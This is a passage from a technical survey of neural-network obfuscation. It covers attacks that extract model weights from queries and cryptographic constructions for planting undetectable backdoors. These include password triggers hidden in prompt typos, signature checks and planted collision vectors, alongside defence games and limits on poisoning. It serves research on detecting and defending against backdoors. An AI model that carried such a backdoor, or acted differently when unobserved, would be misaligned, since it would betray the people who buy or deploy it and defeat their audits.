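Transformers need other methods because their attention layers are smooth. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that about d² queries suffice to recover a single attention head of width d exactly. For d = 1, the head has two unknown numbers, v and w. The attacker first submits the single token 1, and the output is v, say 2. The attacker then submits the tokens 2 and 1, and the output is 2 + 2a, where a = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) is the attention on the first token. If the output is 3.5, then a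 = 0.75 and w = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that queries cannot determine the weights of several heads together, because different weights can give the same function. This doesn't matter for obfuscation, where recovering any program with the same function is enough. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered working equivalents of complete transformer blocks with eight heads, a feed-forward network and the usual normalisation steps.

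| Attack | Parameters in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, one hidden layer | 100,480 | Output error of at most 2^−25 after about 3 million queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, eight hidden layers | 1.2 million | Signs only |
| Liu and colleagues, eight hidden layers | About 7,000 to 25,000 | Relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Zheng and colleagues, one transformer block | Up to 1,049,088 | Relative error below 10^−14 in 64-bit arithmetic and up to 0.8% in a 16-bit format, after at most about 500,000 queries |

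A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 6,700 times as large as the largest of these targets. If the rate for the largest transformer blocks, 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, held for the whole model, an attacker would need 2 to 4 billion queries, but nobody has shown that it would hold. Zheng and colleagues attacked a single synthetic block, chose arbitrary real vectors as its input tokens, and saw the full output vector. A customer of a language model can submit only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and sees only text or, at most, some probabilities. Zheng and colleagues mention other work from November 2026 that recovers several layers at once, but only from small synthetic models that return the vectors at every position. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, attackers have extracted only limited information from production language models, such as the width and the embedding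 matrix, which turns tokens into vectors.

Many shallow networks can provably be learned from queries. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates every ReLU network with one hidden layer. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) shows how to exactly recover networks of depth two, and many of depth three, provided their weights avoid certain coincidences. If PRFs exist, no such theorem can cover all deeper networks, because a network that computes a PRF and is protected against fractional inputs cannot be learned from queries. A theorem about deeper trained networks would therefore have to use some property that training gives them.

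An approximate copy wouldn't be enough either, because VBB requires the obfuscated program to compute exactly the same function. A copy that is right on 99.9% of inputs may be wrong on the ones that contain the secret. For example, if a model responds to a secret 128-bit phrase, a copy without that response still matches the model on almost every input. To show that trained networks are trivial to obfuscate, someone would have to find an efficient algorithm that recovers the exact function using only the queries customers can make.

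### Do a model's outputs look random enough?

Bitansky and colleagues' theorems on auxiliary input apply to any family of functions with enough pseudo-entropy, even if no one designed it to defeat obfuscation. Enough means that, on some fixed set of inputs, the outputs look as if they contain more random bits than the obfuscated program has bits.

Eight billion 16-bit weights hold at most 1.28 × 10^11 bits, or 16 gigabytes. If the obfuscated model is no larger than this, its outputs on the set must look like at least 1.28 × 10^11 bits of randomness, plus a margin of, say, 128 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 2^17 = 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so the set would need at least 7.5 billion inputs with one-token answers. If a typical answer contains only one bit of surprise, the set would need at least 128 billion inputs.

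The theorems allow sets of any polynomial size, so these numbers alone are not an obstacle. The harder requirement is that an observer who can query the model on other inputs must be unable to tell its answers on the set from random values.

With a language model, the observer can detect a randomly replaced answer in several ways. They can ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. If the model always picks its most likely next token, they can also check a long answer against itself. For example, if the answer to a prompt is "The treaty ended the war" and the observer adds "The treaty" to the end of that prompt, the model has to continue with "ended the war". A random replacement would almost certainly fail this check. The check covers every token of an answer except the first, so long answers add less than their length suggests.

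Successful distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers, is further evidence against high pseudo-entropy, because a copy that predicts the answers well can be used to distinguish them from random replacements. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews a decade of such attacks and concludes that queries alone are enough to approximate a model or reconstruct part of it.

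But a good copy doesn't rule out high pseudo-entropy, because small errors add up. If each answer still contains 0.01 bits that the copy cannot predict, then 1.28 × 10^13 answers contain 1.28 × 10^11 such bits. To rule out high pseudo-entropy, the unpredictable part of each answer would have to shrink towards zero as the copy learned from more queries, and nobody has shown that it does.

A model can't reach the theorem's bound by memorising random strings, however many it memorises, because any program that reproduces them must be large enough to store them. Suppose a model has memorised a million 128-bit keys from its training data and outputs each one in response to a particular prompt. These answers contain 1.28 × 10^8 truly random bits, a thousandth of what the theorem needs. A program's outputs can appear to contain more random bits than the program has bits only if it computes them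 from a shorter secret.

A PRF does this. With a 128-bit key and 37-bit inputs, it has 2^37, or about 1.37 × 10^11, one-bit outputs that look random, which is enough for an obfuscated program of this size. If the obfuscator is allowed to enlarge the program, the inputs need to be only slightly longer. The theorems would therefore apply to a family of trained models that each contained such a function with a secret key.

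Someone could show that this argument doesn't apply to trained models by finding an efficient algorithm that always compresses a model's answers on such a set to fewer bits than the obfuscated program has. The algorithm could query the model on inputs outside the set. A proof that trained models have enough pseudo-entropy would rule out VBB only when attackers may hold auxiliary input, and the attacker might learn only one meaningless bit.

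### Can a language model play the part of D?

The tester D in the 2001 proof runs the code it receives as input. Language models can do this too, at least on a small scale. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to run tiny transformers from their weights. Each training step used a different transformer, so the model could not memorise the answers. Its accuracy stopped at 45%, about the level achievable by ignoring the transformer's feed-forward weights. Breaking the computation into steps raised accuracy to 99.0% on transformers that were not used in training.

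Those transformers had one layer of width 8. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights is far too large to take its own code as input in the same way. At 17 bits per token, its weights would take up at least 7.5 billion tokens, 7,500 times the capacity of a million-token context window.

A model can get around the length limit by using tools. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave Claude part of a small language model as arrays in a Python tool, instead of pasting the weights into the prompt. Claude was not allowed to run the network, but a model with such a tool could in principle run programs much longer than its context window. This doesn't help an attacker, who can already run the obfuscated model on their own computer. D is useful to the attacker because it contains a secret and releases information only to someone whose code passes its test.

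The 2001 construction avoids the length problem because D processes one gate at a time, and a 262-bit query to Hom would easily fit in a prompt. But an ordinary language model has few of the construction's other parts.

| Part of the 2001 construction | Closest equivalent in an ordinary language model |
|---|---|
| C, which returns β on the secret input α | A memorised string, or a secret phrase that triggers a particular response |
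| D's ability to run other programs | Step-by-step execution of small programs, with occasional errors |
| E and Hom, which encrypt bits and compute on them with a secret key | None, unless the model has a secret key and can apply a cipher with it reliably |
| B, which returns α to anyone who submits encryptions of β | None |

A company could supply the missing parts in a hidden system prompt containing the keys, the strings and instructions for answering each kind of query. Transformers with a long hidden chain of thought can in principle follow such instructions. But the model would have to follow them very reliably, because the attacker needs a correct answer from Hom for every gate. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications per token, which require more than 2 trillion gates, so even an error rate of one in a billion would cause more than 2,000 wrong answers.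 The model would also have to keep the prompt secret from users who ask for it in clever ways, because the counterexample fails if queries reveal the secret.

Researchers could test both requirements by writing such a prompt, measuring the error rate and trying to extract the key with ordinary questions. If the prompt met both requirements, no VBB obfuscator could protect models together with prompts of this kind. It might still be possible to obfuscate a trained model's weights without the prompt.

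A failure wouldn't show that trained models are safe to obfuscate, because an attacker may have other ways to use the models' code. AES has nothing like Hom either, yet attackers broke its early white-box versions.

### What gradient training can find

Training might produce the missing parts by itself. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly measures the network's error on one example or a small batch and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

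Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, SGD can learn it too, with a network of polynomial size and a polynomial number of steps. The network has to start from specially constructed weights that make SGD imitate the other algorithm. These weights don't depend on which function the network will learn.

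SGD still cannot learn every function that is easy to compute, because no efficient algorithm can learn a PRF from examples. Someone who knows the key could build the PRF into the starting weights, but Abbe and Sandon exclude this case because the network would then have nothing left to learn.

How the gradients are calculated also matters, as parity functions show. A parity function on 128 input bits outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. Each example gives one linear equation, so an ordinary algorithm can find the subset from a few more than 128 random examples. But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average error over the whole dataset gives almost no information about which subset is correct.

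Abbe and Sandon make this precise for gradient descent that uses the full dataset, with random noise of size σ in its calculations. The probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) · P^(1/4),

where J is the total size of the gradients that the network would see if its labels were random, and P measures how well one function in the class predicts another. For these parity functions P = 2^−128, so P^(1/4) = 2^−32. To do noticeably better than guessing, J would have to be billions of times as large as the noise. SGD on single examples does not face this limit and can learn parities from the special starting weights, even with some noise.

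*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) finds that SGD with batches of b examples becomes able to imitate any algorithm that learns from examples when the error in each gradient falls below 1/(8b). For a batch of 1,000 examples, that is 1/8,000. However, no amount of precision would help SGD learn a PRF.

The hardness of learning PRFs doesn't settle whether real models can contain one, for two reasons. First, training data can contain more than examples of a function's inputs and outputs. A language model's data might include a description of AES and, in some leaked document, a secret key. The model could memorise the key and apply the cipher step by step, without having to infer the function from examples. It would then compute a PRF, but the key would stay secret only if users couldn't get the model to output it.

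The second reason is that training starts from random weights. Carlini and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, and some of that difficulty might remain after training. But this result covers only learners that see statistical averages, and attackers who choose their own queries can do much more. All the successful extractions in the table above used chosen queries.

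*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a related objection to cryptographic results about hidden behaviour in models, that "SGD is not a cryptographer" and won't invent sophisticated obfuscation by accident. The paper hypothesises that ordinary safety training can nevertheless act as the adversary in those results. Even if it is right, a model whose bad behaviour is hard to detect is very different from one that contains a keyed cipher and a program for computing on its ciphertexts. The objection is therefore stronger against the 2001 counterexample, which needs these parts to work together.

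### When the trainer plants the secret

A dishonest trainer doesn't need SGD to find anything. They can train an ordinary network h, build a network U from the unobfuscatable family by hand, and join the two with a selector:

H(0, x) = h(x) and H(1, x) = U(x).

The rough estimate for AES suggests that U needs about 240 million nonzero weights, which would add only 3% to a model with 8 billion weights. The trainer can also attach a valuable secret, as the contrived signature scheme does with its signing key. If r is a confidential training record and γ is U's secret string, the network can return r ⊕ γ along with U's answers. Anyone with a working copy of the code can then recover r, but users who can only make queries cannot.

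Kalavasis and colleagues describe a setting in which someone might do this. A bank hires an outside consultancy to train a model that decides on loans, then tests the finished model on past applications. These tests measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they could easily miss a component that is active only on unusual ones. They also cite a 2022 construction for a different kind of backdoor, which adds a signature check to any deep network. Such tests can't reveal this backdoor, because nobody who can only query the original and modified networks can feasibly find an input on which they differ.

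The bank could look for U in the weights before obfuscating the model, since a large block of hand-set weights might stand out. It could also train the model itself. Planted networks prove that no obfuscator can protect every model that performs well on ordinary data, but they don't affect a company that trains its own model honestly.

The impossibility would apply to that company if one realistic training procedure produced networks containing a secret that an attacker could learn from any equivalent program but not from queries. Proving the opposite would require constructing an obfuscator for the networks from one realistic training procedure and showing that a simulator can match every attacker.

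## What can weaker obfuscation already hide in a neural network?

No obfuscator can give every network the VBB guarantee, but weaker tools can still hide a lot from someone who has all the weights. The clearest results concern backdoors, which let a dishonest trainer secretly control a model's answers. In some cases, someone with complete access to a network's code still can't tell whether it has a backdoor.

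### Backdoors that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. For example, a loan applicant with the key might get approval by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

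A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectability covers algorithms that also have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger because anyone with the weights can also make any query.

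Goldwasser and her co-authors achieve black-box undetectability for any model by adding the signature check. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the check, but someone with the weights might notice it.

The proofs of white-box undetectability apply to only two kinds of shallow network, both built on random features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem cryptographers believe to be hard, such as a noisy lattice problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these proofs cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

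### Obfuscating the whole network

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks with iO. The honest procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network f.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C that reads each input number to a fixed number of bits.
3. Obfuscate C with iO.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

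A dishonest trainer changes C before step 3. The new circuit treats the most significant bits of the input as the data and the remaining bits as a possible password. If the password is right, the circuit returns an answer the trainer chose in advance. Otherwise it returns the same answer as C.

To check the password, the circuit uses a pseudorandom generator G with λ input bits and 2λ output bits. The trainer picks a secret λ-bit string s and stores y = G(s) in the circuit, which accepts a password p if G(p) = y. The proof that nobody can detect this has two steps:

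1. Replace y with a truly random string of 2λ bits. Nobody can notice the change, because G's outputs look random.
2. Now almost certainly no password works. With λ = 128, G has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^256 possible strings, so y is one of them with probability at most 2^−128. The circuit therefore computes the same function as C, and by the guarantee of iO nobody can tell their obfuscations apart.

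The backdoored and honest circuits are therefore indistinguishable after obfuscation, and remain so when converted into networks. Since iO only guarantees this for circuits of the same size, honest trainers have to pad their circuits to the size of one with a password check.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an ordinary hard puzzle could not replace G. Suppose the dishonest circuit contained a logical formula that has a solution, and the honest circuit contained one that has no solution. There is an efficient algorithm with that formula's solution built in, and it would detect the backdoor. The secret therefore has to be random, and the puzzle has to be hard for a random secret.

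The circuit contains G(s) but not the password s, so even its unobfuscated code would not reveal s. Obfuscating the circuit with iO hides the existence of the password check. An efficient attacker who has the code is no better at telling whether the network has this backdoor than one who can only query it, which is what VBB would require.

A customer who learned the password could reuse it on other inputs, so the trainer also makes the circuit check a digital signature on the significant bits. The trainer can then sell one altered input without letting the buyer make more. The construction assumes only iO and one-way functions, which are enough to build G and the signatures.

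### What the conversion costs

Suppose that changing every input number by at most δ changes the network's output by at most Lδ. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the circuit reads k bits of each, step 2 changes the output by at most L/2^k.

Step 4 is harder because a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot exactly extract a number's bits near the points where they change. The converted network therefore runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n numbers and returns the median. Enough copies avoid these points to make the median reliable.

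Kalavasis and colleagues' bounds imply a total error of at most 7L/2^k for an honest network. With L = 1,000 and k = 32, this is less than two millionths, so a label can change only if the original output was that close to the decision threshold. The construction affects the network's size much more than its accuracy. For an image with 784 pixels, the network must contain 1,569 copies of a circuit that obfuscation has already made very large.

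### Passwords inside prompts

Text has no least significant bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a binary code in a prompt. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo of it stands for 1. To hide a 128-bit password this way, the prompt would need at least 128 words that each have a common typo.

The obfuscated program decodes every prompt and uses G to check whether the result is the right password. If it is, a second, malicious model answers the prompt. Otherwise, the original model does. Tokens are already discrete, so the conversion doesn't add the rounding errors described above.

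This result is weaker than the one for classifiers. It assumes that a suitable steganographic function exists, and the formal definition only requires the code to be recoverable. It doesn't require the prompt to still read naturally. The result also leaves out the signature check, so anyone who learns the password can use it in other prompts.

### A backdoor without an obfuscator

A backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 construction for random Fourier features has this problem, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. Their own construction gives the owner a provable advantage in a class of deep networks, and it doesn't use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

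The networks take vectors of bounded integers as inputs. The first layer multiplies an input x by an m × n matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this layer unchanged but can change the later layers, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. This condition excludes ordinary ReLU but allows leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant.

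The owner knows a vector z, with every entry 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives almost the same output on x and x + z. For example, if A has the single row (0.7, 1.2, −0.4, 0.9) and z = (1, −1, 1, 1), the inputs (5, 3, 2, 7) and (6, 2, 3, 8) both give 12.6. An owner could use such collisions to make a system treat two different inputs as a match.

A random matrix usually has vectors like z. There are 2^n candidates, and each keeps all m entries of Az within κ√n of zero with probability roughly κ^m, so some candidate should succeed when κ is about 2^(−n/m). Finding a vector that works for κ anywhere near that small is infeasible if standard lattice problems are hard. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then sampling rows of A that are almost perpendicular to it. This slightly favours matrices with many such vectors,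 but most random matrices have nearly the same number, so the distribution hardly changes.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Theorem 7 bounds the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks by √(m/n), so even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The theorem also measures the backdoor's strength as the ratio of the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can find for two different inputs to the distance that z guarantees. This ratio grows like 2^(n/m), divided by a polynomial factor and by a factor for the distortion in later layers. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 3%, and 2^(n/m) is 2^1000.

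Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a vector. A linear classifier identified the type of clothing from these vectors with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The owner could make the distance between a picture and its altered version orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other pictures of the same type.

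However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance for such networks as an open problem.

In another experiment, with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector gave Az a length of 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. A random matrix of this size would almost never have a vector that makes Az this short, so a detector with unlimited time could tell that one had been planted. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient detectors could not, but they have not proved it.

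An honest trainer can use the same vector to prove ownership of the network. The trainer publishes z, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives almost the same output on z and on the zero vector.

Researchers have also tried to backdoor existing image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* relies on the hardness of finding a sparse pattern in high-dimensional data, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) supports its method with tests against several defences.

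### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in the weights might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of functions with yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
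3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender has the function's full code and can draw random inputs. The attacker has to choose f before seeing x*, because otherwise the defender could not win. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that answers yes only at x* and an f* that answers yes only at some other random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost certainly see a function with one exceptional input, along with a different, ordinary input.

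How often a defender with unlimited computing power can win depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can answer yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is larger. The defender can therefore win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, written ε = o(1/d).

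To win, the defender runs the function they received on a batch of random inputs, uses the results to predict what its answer should be on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If ε is small, most batches contain no altered inputs, so the predictions are based on f's values even when the defender has f*. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes a majority vote.

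For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^−6, the proof uses batches of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because they allow larger batches. But if ε is at least about 1/d, the attacker can change the answer on one of d inputs whose answers are independent of each other, and the defender can't detect the change from the other answers.

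### Between learning and obfuscation

The best prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient defender can use an efficient learning algorithm instead if the class has one. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if some efficient algorithm can, with high probability, find a good approximation to any function in it from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable if ε is below some inverse polynomial.

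If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker chooses f to be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a random key K and a one-bit output. After seeing the input x*, the attacker builds f*, an obfuscated circuit that contains K punctured at x* and a stored wrong answer for x*.

The proof compares both functions with an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the right answer for x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one gives f*, and nobody can notice this change either, because the PRF's output at x* looks like a random bit to someone with only the punctured key.

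The functions f and f* differ on just one of 2^n inputs, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. Networks of polynomial size can compute all of these circuits, so the result also applies to networks as a class.

Decision trees show that defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to find the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

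Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input whose leaf is deeper than 20. A random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000/2^21, or about 0.05%. Suppose also that x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*. Every input that matches x* on the bits checked along either path gets different answers from f and f*, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is below 2^−40, a + b must exceed 40. Since a is almost always at most 20, b must then be greater than 20, and the defender rejects x*.

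This takes a single evaluation of the tree. Decision trees aren't yet an example of a natural class that is defendable but not learnable, because efficient algorithms can learn them by choosing their own queries, and a defender with the code can run any query. Christiano and colleagues separate the two properties with an artificial class of random functions. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

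| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable from random examples? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC-learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | Unknown, but learnable with chosen queries | Yes, with one evaluation |
| Random functions computed with a random oracle | No | Yes |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if discrete cube roots are hard to compute | Unknown |
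| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and iO exist |

Efficient defendability therefore lies between learnability, which lets a defender predict the correct answer, and obfuscation, which can hide errors from the defender. The proof for polynomial-size circuits doesn't settle whether the same holds for logarithmic-depth circuits, because obfuscated circuits may be deeper than that. The theorems also don't determine which of these categories ordinarily trained networks fall into.

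### How much should a buyer worry?

iO is still far too inefficient for real networks. Bogdanov and colleagues add that Kalavasis and colleagues' honest networks are themselves contrived, since they have to contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer today could reasonably refuse such a network. This is a good objection to treating the iO theorem as a description of current attacks, but it doesn't apply to the constructions that tamper only with random weights. Those constructions are much cheaper, although their proofs cover only particular architectures.

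All of these backdoors also need a trainer who can choose weights, random numbers or the function itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can choose only the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. If training on those labels installs the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

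Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a key that was cryptographically hard to learn. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone do not provide.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well during training and badly elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO construction, but that a trained model could still be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with access to the training process may have information that the theorem assumes the defender lacks. For example, anyone with the original key K in their construction could easily spot the trigger.

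A buyer may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Adding noise to the inputs would destroy a password in the least significant bits, and a second language model could correct the typos in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues accept this but say an attacker could modify the backdoor to survive such defences. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The method works if the buyer knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoors can also survive a little further training.

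Christiano and colleagues describe a more general approach by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in which the defender queries a suspect model and uses its responses to produce answers that are accurate on average. Efficient versions exist for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, but the impossibility for general circuits suggests that such methods need the function to have some structure of this kind.

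A buyer can prevent backdoors in random weights by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them correctly. The trainer then cannot plant z or anything like it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They also help only if the buyer already knows which training algorithm to request, and many buyers hire an outside trainer because they don't know.
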